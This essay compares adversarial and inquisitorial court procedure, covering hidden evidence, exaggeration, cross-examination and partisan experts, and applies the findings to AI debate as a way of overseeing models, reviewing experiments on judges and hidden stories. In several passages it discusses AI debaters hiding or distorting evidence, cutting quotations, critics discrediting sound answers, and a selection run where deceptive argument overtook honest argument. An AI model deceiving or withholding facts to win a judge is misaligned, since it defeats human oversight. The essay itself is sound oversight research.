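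In the working paper *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) looked at the verdicts in cases where the decisive fact never came out, a theme they returned to in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004). Under Shin's theory, the judges should have worked out which side was more likely to have had evidence and counted the silence against that side. They didn't reason this way, and those in the adversarial procedure were also more inclined than those in the inquisitorial one to split the money equally.

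Splitting the award ignores what the judge could infer from silence, even though it feels fair. Suppose that in the machine example the buyer is owed either 100 or nothing. A judge who always splits after silence is wrong by 50 every time. A judge who awards the buyer the full 100 is wrong by 100 in 10 of the 45 silent cases and exactly right in the rest, so the average error is about 22. If real judges behave like Block and Parker's participants, Shin's advantage for adversarial procedure is mostly theoretical.

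The experiments suggest that AI debate is better suited to questions where both debaters can see the material. The 2018 design meets that condition, as do debates over a text that both debaters can read but the judge cannot. The condition would not hold if the debaters searched separately and each returned with documents the other had never seen.

### Evidence that parties can exaggerate

In the cases discussed so far, a party could hide a fact but not distort it. Real evidence can be distorted, and Gordon Tullock, the economist whose work Zywicki reviews, thought this was a strong argument against adversarial trials. By his rough arithmetic, if each party supplies 45% of the resources in an American case and the government 10%, then 45% of the effort goes into misleading the court, because one party is in the wrong. If an inquisitorial court supplied 90% and each party 5%, only 5% would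 go into misleading it.

Tullock's arithmetic assumes that a dollar spent hiding the truth is as effective as a dollar spent revealing it. This is doubtful when evidence is hard to fake, because one genuine document can undo a lot of expensive evasion. It is also doubtful when the judge expects parties to exaggerate and allows for it.

*Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models that second possibility. A plaintiff and a defendant both know the true amount of damages, while the judge knows only the likely range. Testifying has a fixed cost. Distorting the truth adds a cost that rises with the square of the distortion, since a bigger lie needs more obliging experts and more invented detail.

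Suppose expected damages are $100,000 and testifying has a fixed cost of $10,000. If the true damages are between $90,000 and $110,000, neither party testifies, because testimony could not change the award by enough to cover its cost, and the judge awards $100,000. Above $110,000 only the plaintiff testifies, and below $90,000 only the defendant does.

When the plaintiff does testify, he exaggerates. If the true damages are *x* and he claims *c*, the exaggeration costs him ½(*c* − *x*)². The first small step away from the truth costs almost nothing and raises the award, so he always takes it. In equilibrium, the claim and the truth are related by

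*x* = *c* − 1 + e^−(*c* − 110)

A plaintiff who is owed about 110.4 claims 111, and one who is owed about 112.05 claims 113. The exaggeration grows towards 1 but never passes it, because at that point another unit of exaggeration would cost as much as it could bring in. The judge knows the formula, works backwards from the claim and awards the right amount. The plaintiff gains nothing by exaggerating, but would be awarded too little for an honest claim, because the judge would mark that down too.

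Exaggeration therefore wastes money in this model without misleading anybody. The waste is larger when exaggerating is cheaper. If it cost a tenth as much, by the same reasoning the exaggeration could approach 10, and the plaintiff would spend up to 5 on it instead of up to 0.5.

In a later version of the paper, Emons and Fluet (2011) compare this with an inquisitorial judge who decides in advance whether to hear neither party, one or both. A judge who hears both averages their claims. Each party then has half as much influence on the award and so exaggerates less. Together they spend less on distortion, but both incur the fixed cost of testifying.

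Which procedure does better depends mainly on how much accuracy is worth. If it is worth very little, the inquisitorial judge does better because he saves money by hearing nobody. If it is worth a great deal, he does better because he always hears at least one party, whereas the adversarial judge must guess when both stay silent. In between, the adversarial procedure does better because the parties come forward only when the truth is far from what the judge would have assumed. But when distortion costs a lot overall and appearing costs little, the inquisitorial judge does better however much accuracy is worth, by always calling both parties.

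All of this assumes that the judge knows exactly how strong the deterrent to distortion is. A judge who overestimates it will correct too little, for example by subtracting 1 from a claim inflated by 10. The players in the number game failed at an easier inference. An AI model can write a distorted argument as easily as an accurate one, so in AI debate nearly all of the deterrent has to come from the risk that the opponent will expose the distortion.

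### Cross-examination can reduce accuracy

Lawyers' usual answer to hidden or distorted evidence is cross-examination. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". In a less quoted part of the passage, he warned that a lawyer can also use it to make the truth look false. Fluet and Lanzi ask what happens when a questioner can make an honest witness look dishonest.

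In their model, there are either one or two pieces of evidence. The first points towards one party but may mislead. The second, if it exists, settles the question. Suppose the plaintiff produces a favourable first piece and the defendant produces nothing. Either there is no second piece, or the plaintiff is hiding one that would lose him the case and the defendant never found it. The judge thinks hiding is possible but unlikely, so would rule for the plaintiff.

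Now the defendant's lawyer may question the plaintiff. The questioning tests whether the plaintiff is hiding something, but honest plaintiffs sometimes fail it. The lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail, honest or not, so he makes the test as harsh as he can while a failure still persuades the judge. At that level, a plaintiff who fails is equally likely to deserve to win or to lose. In the numerical example, 85% of the plaintiffs who are hiding something fail, as do 44% of those who are not.

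Moving the exactly even cases from the plaintiff to the defendant corrects as many errors as it creates, so the court is no more accurate than before on any given evidence. But both sides now search less. Good evidence wins less often, so the plaintiff has less reason to look for it, and in the example his chance of finding it falls from 86% to 79%. The defendant can attack the plaintiff's testimony instead of looking for the missing piece, and his chance of finding it falls from 50% to 31%. Working through the model with these figures gives an error rate of about 26%, compared with 23% when the court allows no cross-examination.

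The remedy is redirect examination, in which the witness's own side asks further questions after the attack. Redirect rescues more honest plaintiffs than dishonest ones, and decisions on a given body of evidence become more accurate than they were without any questioning. The plaintiff still searches less for evidence than he would without questioning, so the overall effect could be positive or negative. Questions from the judge can serve the same purpose as redirect. In the American debate over campus sexual assault hearings, one proposal was for the accused to submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most useful ones.

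These results come from a model, and Fluet and Lanzi note how little evidence exists on what cross-examination does in real courts. The mechanism should still worry anyone who trains an AI critic. A critic rewarded for persuading the judge that an answer is flawed has the cross-examiner's incentive to discredit sound answers too. The 2018 rules let the debaters take turns, so a debater under attack can reply. A shorter format, in which the judge decides right after the critic speaks, would remove that chance to reply, which is the most important safeguard in Fluet and Lanzi's model.

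### Evidence that prosecutors did not disclose

In a criminal case, the police usually get to the evidence first. They take statements and send samples to the laboratory, and the defence may never learn that some of this material exists. American law therefore requires the prosecution to disclose certain evidence, rather than relying on the defence to find it. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that the prosecution violates due process if it withholds favourable evidence that the accused has requested and that is material to guilt or punishment. Later decisions extended the duty to cases where the defence made no request and to evidence that only the police knew about.

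John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery in which a man was killed, but said his companion, Boblit, had done the killing. Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted the killing. Brady learned of it only after a court had sentenced him to death and he had lost his appeal. His lawyer had enough of a clue to ask for the statements, but an opponent with a clue can bring out a hidden fact only by also being able to check that the answer is complete.

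John Thompson's lawyers had even less to work with. Prosecutors in New Orleans convicted him of an armed robbery in 1985 and then of a murder. The robber had left blood on a victim's clothing, and the prosecutors never gave the defence a laboratory report of the blood type, which was not Thompson's. An investigator working for Thompson found the report in 1999, about a month before his scheduled execution. Thompson had chosen not to testify at his murder trial because of the robbery conviction. He testified at a second murder trial in 2003, and the jury acquitted him.

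Adversarial procedure should handle evidence like the blood report well, because the report was short, hard to dispute and very useful to one side. If Thompson's lawyers had had a copy, they would have needed no special skill to use it.

Gross and colleagues (2020), in *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent*, studied the first 2,400 cases in the US National Registry of Exonerations and found that police, prosecutors or other officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defence in 44% of them. This isn't the rate for convictions in general, because the registry includes only convictions that someone eventually found to be mistaken, and the study couldn't count evidence that is still hidden.

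A sceptical jury would not have solved the problem. Most prosecution files presumably contain no laboratory report that clears the defendant, so a jury learns almost nothing from not hearing of one. Placing the burden of proof on the prosecution does not help much either, because it forces prosecutors to produce evidence of guilt, and once they have produced enough, a contrary fact in the file can only hurt them. The legal duty to disclose is only a partial answer. Under the Supreme Court's later test, evidence is material only if there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result, and before the trial the prosecutor applies that test.

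Some states have tried to give the defence access to the prosecution's file. Texas passed such a law in 2013, after Michael Morton had spent nearly 25 years in prison for a murder he did not commit. Open files turn much of the prosecution's private information into shared information, though the defence still won't see a report in them that the police never put there.

When AI debaters search for evidence, a developer could close that gap by having software record every document a debater opens and give the full list to its opponent. The opponent would still have to use the list, which is less certain when both debaters are copies of one model, because both may tend to hide the same fact.

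## Witnesses and experts who take a side

Opposition between the parties can change evidence before any judge hears it, even if nobody hides or invents anything. A laboratory report has the same contents whichever party submits it, but much other evidence depends on how a witness puts a memory into words or how an expert turns a thick file into a score. One of the parties has usually contacted the witness or expert before they do this.

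In a car accident case that Harvard Law School uses for teaching, some of the evidence is easier for a side to shape than the rest. Murray's *A Comparative Law Experiment* describes how a student, Raymond Cluney, broke a vertebra when the car he was riding in hit Alfrieda Borak's at a crossing where Borak had a stop sign. A police officer measured 72 feet of skid marks. Borak was certain that she had stopped and looked both ways. A neighbour, Christina Godard, had seen a car enter the crossing slowly without stopping, just before she went back indoors. The length of the skid marks doesn't depend on which side calls the officer to testify. Godard's memory is easier to shape, because "she crept out" and "she drove straight past the sign" could both describe what she saw.

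### Witnesses who have spoken to a lawyer

Sheppard and Vidmar tested how far a lawyer can shape testimony in two experiments from 1980, which Robertson and Yokum cite in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*. Undergraduates playing witnesses, 52 in one study and 51 in the other, watched a film of a fight. An undergraduate playing a lawyer then interviewed each witness, either for a client or as a neutral. At a trial a week after the fight, witnesses whose interviewer had a client tended to favour that client. This bias carried over to people who had not seen the film and knew only the testimony, changing their view of the facts and of who was responsible.

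The testimony depended heavily on the lawyer. Partisan lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism, roughly a willingness to manipulate people, often obtained testimony that hurt their own client. Sheppard and Vidmar expected trained lawyers to have more influence than undergraduates, but acknowledged that real courts may have safeguards their simulation lacked.

Vidmar and Laird followed this up in *Adversary Social Roles* (1983), which found that witnesses to the same event described it differently once one side had called them. This is harder to prevent than coaching, because a ban on rehearsing witnesses, like the one Damaska reports from continental Europe, doesn't help if a witness leans towards a party simply because that party called her.

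When each side calls a witness and both slant their testimony equally towards the side that called them, the judge may end up near the truth. But many accidents have only one bystander, and the party who calls her benefits from her slant. Under inquisitorial procedure, the court would call her, so she would have no side to favour.

### Cross-examination also changes correct answers

In Fluet and Lanzi's model, harsh questioning makes an honest witness look dishonest without changing the witness's evidence. Experiments with real witnesses suggest that questioning may change the evidence too. In *I Don't Think That's What Really Happened* (2003), Zajac and Hayne questioned five- and six-year-olds about a visit to a police station, and months later asked them the kind of questions lawyers ask in cross-examination. Most of the children changed at least one answer, and they gave up correct answers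 about as readily as wrong ones. In later work, nine- and ten-year-olds were better at dropping wrong answers but still abandoned many correct ones. *The Effect of Cross-Examination on the Accuracy of Adult Eyewitness Testimony* (Valentine and Maras, 2011) found that adults became less accurate as well.

Accuracy falls because a witness who is mostly right has more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Suppose she answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. If cross-examination then makes her reverse 30% of her answers, right and wrong alike, she loses 24 correct answers and gains 6, which leaves her with 62. To break even, the questioning would have to reverse her wrong answers at four times the rate of her right ones, or nine times the rate if she had started with 90 right. Cross-examination is therefore most likely to do harm when the witness was reliable to begin with,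 and it has the best chance of helping when she was often wrong.

### Advocates who come to believe their side

Advocates also come to favour their side very quickly. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a classroom exercise at two leading American law schools, in which students argued an insider-trading case, *United States v. Newman*, as if before the Supreme Court. A near-random procedure assigned each student to be the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer or a justice. After the argument, which took ten minutes in most semesters, the students predicted who would win.

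Among the 391 students, about half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the justices and a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. All of them were predicting the outcome of the same case, so the lawyers on at least one side must have been wrong on average. Most had learned their role no more than 40 minutes earlier, but the gap was about the same in one semester when students had known theirs for five days.

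Before answering, half the students in the last two semesters read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. Among students who got their roles in class, the gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points for those who saw the reminder and 31 for those who did not. There is little sign that the reminder helped, but Spamann's sample was too small to rule out a useful effect.

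Earlier experiments by Loewenstein, Babcock and their co-authors found the same bias in a dispute about facts. Students who had spent half an hour preparing one party's case overestimated its strength, and the two sides then often failed to settle. In 1997 Babcock and colleagues removed the bias by asking participants to list the weaknesses of their own case.

That remedy has since looked less dependable. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tried it on 468 students from twelve law schools. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in the students' predictions of what a court would decide, but not in their estimates of a fair settlement. They also describe a study in which a similar prompt failed with practising lawyers who had real cases. In another experiment, Engel and Glöckner offered advocates 100 euros for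 an accurate prediction. The offer made no difference, which suggests that the advocates weren't exaggerating on purpose.

Sincere bias weakens one of the better arguments for having each side search for its own evidence. In the stabbing experiment by Lind and colleagues, students on the side with the worse facts kept looking, which corrected some of the imbalance. But they could see which of their facts were unfavourable. An advocate who has convinced himself that a weak case is strong may not notice that he needs to keep looking.

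### The same offenders, scored for opposite sides

The best evidence about experts comes from American hearings on whether to keep a sex offender locked up after his sentence ends. Twenty states had laws allowing this when the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* described the research. The courts rely heavily on experts who score the offender on standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) is scored out of 40 and requires a good deal of judgment, such as whether a man is glib or superficially charming. Another instrument, the Static-99R, has a maximum score of 12 and relies mostly on recorded facts such as age and previous convictions.

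In real cases, the state's experts report much higher PCL-R scores than the defence's, as Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) note in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* But this doesn't show that being hired changes an expert's opinion, since lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. To separate the two explanations, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists.

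The experts received two days of free, genuine training on both instruments. A few weeks later they returned and were paid $400 to score files they believed were part of a large set of real cases. Before scoring, each expert spent 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to work for either the defence or the prosecution. The lawyer's remarks were mild. When playing a defence lawyer, he said that not every sex offender is really at high risk of reoffending, and in both roles he hinted at more paid work. All the experts then scored the same files, and only four realised they were being deceived.

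The table combines figures from Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* and from an account of the study called *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). A "large gap" means the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than two standard errors (about six points on the PCL-R) higher than the defence's expert did.

| | PCL-R (more judgment) | Static-99R (more mechanical) |
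|---|---|---|
| Average difference between the sides | about 3 points in the three main cases | smaller, and statistically significant in one case of four |
| Opposed pairs with a large gap | 29% | 18–20% |

Fewer than 3% of pairs should show a gap this large by chance. The biggest difference between the sides on the PCL-R was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

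Experts still drifted on the Static-99R, the more mechanical instrument, but less than on the PCL-R. After subtracting the roughly 3% that chance would produce, about 26% of PCL-R pairs and 16% of Static-99R pairs had a large gap. Firmer rules seem to have removed about two fifths of the disagreement beyond chance.

Even with a mechanical score, experts can also choose how to report the result. Courts want to know how likely the offender is to reoffend, and the expert answers by quoting the reoffending rate of some comparison group with the same score. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, from Palo Alto University, presents a survey of 109 evaluators in which those who usually worked for the defence favoured ways of reporting that make the risk look as low as possible. Two experts who agree on every item may therefore give the court different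 estimates of risk.

Which side hired an expert explained only part of the variation in scores. In one case, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35, and the defence's from about 17 to 34. The researchers found no traits that identified the experts whose scores most favoured the side that hired them. Experts in public jobs tended to think private practitioners were more at risk of bias, and experienced evaluators tended to think inexperienced ones were. Murrie, who carries out such evaluations, told UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* (2013) that for years he would have called the profession unbiased, because its rules require it to be.

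The experiment probably understates what happens in court. A real expert may work with a lawyer for months, and can interview the offender and decide which other sources to consult. Experts also choose their cases. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about the death penalty. Strong opponents were more willing to work for the defence and more likely to refuse capital cases, while strong supporters were more willing to take them for any party. Some of the difference between opposing experts therefore exists before either side hires them.

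### What jurors make of opposing experts

Even if each side's expert favours that side, a judge or jury might be able to compare the two and work out whose science is better. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence called an expert. The researchers varied how sound that expert's research was and whether the prosecution also called an expert. In some versions, the prosecution's expert explained what was wrong with the defence expert's methods.

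The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, but no better at telling sound research from flawed. Jurors also convicted more often after hearing an opposing expert, whether or not that expert had addressed the research methods. This last result is the most discouraging for AI debate, because a critic's job is to point out specific flaws, and here specific criticism had no more effect than disagreement alone.

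General scepticism hurts the party whose case depends on the science. In this trial that was the defence, which suffered even when its expert's research was sound. An opposing expert can therefore distort a question without saying anything false.

Lawyers made similar complaints long before anyone ran experiments. *The Value of Expert Testimony in Medico-Legal Cases from the Medical Standpoint*, an old medical essay, describes a trial in which the jurors knew little chemistry and practically ignored all the experts. In a survey that Robertson and Yokum cite, federal judges and lawyers said the most frequent problem with expert testimony was experts giving up objectivity for their side. Contributors to The Jury Expert, a magazine about trials, knew of no study that used court records to examine how expert testimony affects juries' decisions. The evidence on jurors' scepticism comes mainly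 from mock trials, where people read or watch a short case and their verdicts have no real consequences.

### Letting the court choose the expert

In *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), the American legal scholar John Langbein argued that Germany's system was better because judges, rather than lawyers, gather and sift the facts. He repeated a trial lawyers' joke that expert witnesses are saxophones, on which the lawyer plays whatever tune he likes. In a German civil case, the court normally selects and instructs the expert, so the expert has no client to please. The parties can comment on the report and ask the expert questions.

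Allen and co-authors replied in 1988 with an article whose subtitle was a plea for "more details and fewer generalities". They stressed how difficult it is to compare the accuracy, efficiency or fairness of the two systems. Their point is hard to dismiss, because the countries also differ in their laws, their legal cultures and the cases that reach trial.

Murray tried to avoid the problem by having his Harvard students try the Cluney case under both procedures in 1997, applying American law both times. The American-style lawyers started with the full file of witness statements and medical reports, while the German-style lawyers started with only their own client's material and public records such as the police report. Murray drew no conclusion about which system was better, because this was one simple case. The same students also played the witnesses and the fact finders in both trials,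 so they already knew the story by the second.

A recent German experiment adds a little evidence about experts who work for the court. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse. Each received a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, then read the same ambiguous file. They rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100 and listed the evidence they found most compelling.

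Among those who used the standard German method, people working for the victim's side gave an average rating of 28, those working for the court 24, and those working for the defence 22. This is the order one would expect, but across the whole experiment the differences in ratings could have been due to chance. People working for the defence also picked more evidence against the allegation than people working for the victim's lawyer. The more natural reading is that there was a small bias in both the ratings and the choice of evidence, although Otzipka and Volbert see bias only in the evidence. The two effects were almost the same size, and their p-values fell just either side of the usual threshold for statistical significance (0.047 for the evidence and 0.060 for the ratings).

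Experts working for the court did not differ reliably from either partisan group, so the experiment only weakly supports Langbein. It also does not separate the effect of whom the experts worked for from the effect of what they had read, because each party's letter presented only that party's view of the case, while the court's letter presented both.

Half the participants used a stricter method developed by intelligence analysts. They listed the relevant evidence in a grid, marked each item as consistent or inconsistent with three rival explanations, and were told to prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. The grid had no significant effect on the ratings or on the choice of evidence. Of the 31 people who used it for the defence, 26 named only evidence that undermined the allegation. Simpler instructions to consider other explanations have done little better in earlier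 studies.

A neutral expert can still be wrong, and a court that appoints only one has no second opinion to compare. The wide range of PCL-R scores in Murrie and colleagues' study shows that such errors can be large. Suppose experts' scores scatter around the right value with a standard deviation of 5 points, and working for a side shifts them by 1.5 points in its favour. A single neutral expert will typically be off by about 5 points. If each party hires an expert at random and the court averages the two scores, the biases cancel and the typical error falls to about 3.5 points. Two neutral experts would do equally well, so most of the gain comes from having a second opinion.

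But parties look for experts who favour them. If one side can afford to consult five experts and use the most favourable, while the other uses the first it finds, the average moves about 3 points towards the richer side. A court that appoints two or three experts itself gets several opinions without the parties selecting them.

Some Australian courts bring the parties' experts together to work through their differences, which lawyers call a "hot tub". Each expert has to defend a score to someone who knows the instrument, rather than to a lawyer or a jury. This should help most when the disagreement comes from a misread file or a doubtful scoring rule, and less when the experts formed different overall impressions, such as how charming a man seemed.

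Another remedy is blinding, which keeps the expert from knowing which side requested the opinion. In ASU News' *Implicit bias*, Neal says that she finds this promising and that many forensic laboratories are adopting it. Blinding should prevent the drift that Murrie and colleagues measured. It can't remove opinions the expert already held, and a party could still order several blind reports and show the court only the most favorable one.

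Courts may have reasons other than accuracy for keeping partisan experts. Hudson notes in *Expert witnesses in the courtroom* that people are more willing to defer to an authority they see as fair. Research on legal procedure has generally found that parties to a dispute consider adversarial procedure fairer. A developer who uses debate to check a model's answers has less need to make the losing debater feel fairly treated, and can choose whatever arrangement produces better evidence.

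Partisan roles most distort answers that rest on memory or discretionary scoring, because many different answers look honest and nobody can compare them with an original. AI debaters don't give eyewitness testimony, but a judge may well ask them for discretionary scores, such as how risky a piece of code is or how strong a body of evidence looks. If they behave like human experts, the side they are assigned will affect the score. It is safer to have debaters quote a passage or run a test, and to get any ratings from several fresh copies of a model that don't know which debater wants them. The judge should see all the ratings so that neither debater can present only the favorable ones.

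## Facts the debaters can quote and the judge cannot look up

AI debate has its best record on questions about a story that both debaters have read and the judge has not. A debater can often settle such a question by quoting a line, and software can confirm that the line is in the story. The first two experiments with these questions found no benefit from debate. Comparing them with later experiments that succeeded helps explain what a judge gains from a debate.

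### How a debate about a hidden story works

The experiments take their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People who had read the whole story wrote the questions. Other people tried to answer them, some with unlimited time and some with 45 seconds to look through the story. Debate researchers usually pick the hard questions, which most of the hurried readers got wrong.

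Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used these steps:

1. The researchers keep two answers to each question: the right one and the most tempting wrong one.
2. Two AI debaters read the story, and each has to defend one of the answers.
3. In each of three rounds, both write up to 150 words without seeing what the other is writing in that round.
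4. A program looks for each quotation in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labels exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified.
5. The judge, who never sees the story, reads the exchange and picks an answer. The instructions tell the judge to trust only verified quotations.

In the consultancy version, the consultant gets 300 words a round so that the judge reads the same amount.

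### From no benefit to large gains

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges 90 seconds to look at the story. The 194 judges answered some questions with only the story. For others they also had short extracts that writers had chosen to support each answer, and for the rest they had the story, the extracts and a written argument for each answer. On about half the questions, accuracy was 68% with the story alone, 73% with extracts, and 72% with extracts and arguments, so adding arguments did not improve accuracy. The ranking was the same on the remaining questions.

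The writers had not replied to each other, so a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments. Sixteen judges, chosen for their performance in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They were right 75% of the time with extracts alone and 72% of the time after also reading the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure.

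In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story, but judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round. The participants were 19 people, most of them from New York University's student debating team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates.

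The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself. It was also worse at defending wrong answers. Judges erred in 13% of cases when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 40% when a human consultant did. They erred more often, in 26% of cases, when a GPT-4 consultant defended the right answer.

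Khan and colleagues made AI debaters much more useful to judges by selecting arguments for persuasiveness. Their strongest debaters wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and another model, which couldn't read the story, chose the one most likely to convince a judge. The table shows judges' accuracy in the experiments that hid the story from them.

| Experiment | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
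|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | people | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | people | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | GPT-4-Turbo, trained as a judge | – | 68% | 77% |

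Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament between twenty AI debaters of different strengths. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. The debate result is encouraging because a developer can reward winning without knowing the answers.

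The debaters in that tournament had not been trained to win debates. Arnesen, Rein and Michael tried such training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. A small model, Llama 3 8B, argued against copies of itself, with the judge's confidence as its reward. This training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, and the trained debater used almost twice as many quoted words. Consultants trained in a similar way convinced the judge more often, but the judge became no more accurate.

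In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) changed the debaters' instructions without changing the models. They started with 35 sets of instructions in seven styles, such as rational argument or emotional appeal, and repeatedly rewrote the better half. One version of the experiment rewarded instructions for winning, and the other rewarded pairs of instructions when the judge reached the right answer. On new questions, the instructions selected for winning did as well as the others or better, and their accuracy dropped less from its level on the training questions.

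In a run with ten questions, instructions that won more often also made judges more accurate, with a correlation of 0.89. But one of the seven styles was deliberately inept, which probably makes the correlation look stronger than it would be among serious debaters. In another run, rational argument was the most successful style until the last two generations, when deception overtook it. Selecting for victory may therefore stop favouring honest argument if it continues long enough.

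### Why hiding the story mattered

Michael and colleagues gave several possible reasons for succeeding where Parrish and colleagues failed. Their debates could run longer, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not read the story. Later results make the first two reasons less likely. Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Their AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and Arnesen and colleagues found that one-round debates helped the judge as much as two-round debates.

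That leaves the hidden story as the most likely explanation. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the text, so an argument helped only if it told them something they would have missed. In the later experiments, judges depended on the debaters for everything they knew about the story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern across the field. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this as a sign that some of the gain comes from finding evidence for the judge rather than making the judge better at checking an answer.

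*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that part of the gain over the judge-alone baseline also comes from seeing any of the text at all. A more demanding comparison is with judges who can read the whole story. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time with the text, 76% after a debate and 48% with no help, so debate closed about 60% of the gap. For human judges, the share depends on how well careful readers would do. Earlier readers had scored 89% on the hard questions, but Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Debate closed nearly the whole gap if the ceiling is 89%, and 70% of it if the ceiling is 100%.

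A judge who has time to read the text should still read it. Debate is useful when the text is too long for that, and the judge may need to see very little of it. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge saw on average 3.5% of the story.

### Quotations did more than arguments

Khan and colleagues separated evidence from argument by running debates in which the debaters could only quote, only argue, or do both. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the side with the wrong answer. The researchers still allowed both, because that format is more natural for human readers. They did not test quotations alone on human judges, but 81% of the judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

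More quotation doesn't always help the judge. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates, but their judges still did worse than judges in debates. A consultant defending a wrong answer can quote at length and leave out the line that would refute it, while an opponent in a debate has every reason to quote that line.

Arnesen and colleagues measured how much the debaters' replies contribute to the judge's accuracy. In what they call double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, but neither side sees the other's case. Accuracy was 68% with one consultant, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with a full debate. So about seven of the nine percentage points that debate gained over one consultant came from giving the judge both cases. At most two came from the replies, and perhaps fewer, since the debaters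 and consultants were trained differently.

Replies may matter more on hard questions. The researchers called a question hard if their debater, before its self-play training, chose to defend the wrong answer. On hard questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time after a debate and 62.0% after double consultancy. On easy questions, the figures were 82.5% and 82.2%.

Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because the honest side would refute lies, but most of its benefit here came from letting the judge compare two selections of evidence. The small model in this experiment may just have been bad at refuting its opponent. Judges in the earlier human study rated people's replies to their opponents at 2.5 out of 5 and GPT-4's at 1.6. Far more capable models are now available, and their replies could well help judges more.

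### What a verified quotation can prove

Without a check on quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to debates where debaters can show verified evidence. The check takes almost no effort and requires no judgment, but it needs a text that everybody accepts as genuine, such as a contract or a hearing transcript. It can't help with something a model knows from its training but cannot trace to a source.

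The label shows only that the words are in the text, so the two sides may still disagree about what they mean. One question in the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues was about an alien ship that had captured some people. The right answer was that the ship wanted to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer was that the masters were bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship says, "My masters will be displeased with me if you arrive in a damaged condition." The writer defending the wrong answer argued that this was just what bounty hunters would want. The story never mentions bounty hunters. The other writer could say so but could not prove it with a quotation.

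A debater can also cut a quotation short. In one of Khan and colleagues' debates, a debater argued that the narrator did not see the character Gorb as a hero, and quoted the narrator as saying, "I wasn't buying it, even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually." An opponent could quote only "I could appreciate his cleverness", and the program would mark that as verified too. The judge would find out only if the other debater noticed the cut and supplied the rest of the sentence.

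Judges also have to respect the labels. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations even though they had been told not to. A stricter design could delete unverified quotations before the judge reads the debate.

### Do the results match the court experiments?

Both debaters have the whole story, so both know every decisive line. In the experiment by Block and colleagues, adversarial procedure did better than inquisitorial procedure when both sides knew the decisive fact, and worse when only one side did. The hidden-story results fit the finding for shared facts, and the judges' mistakes suggest why.

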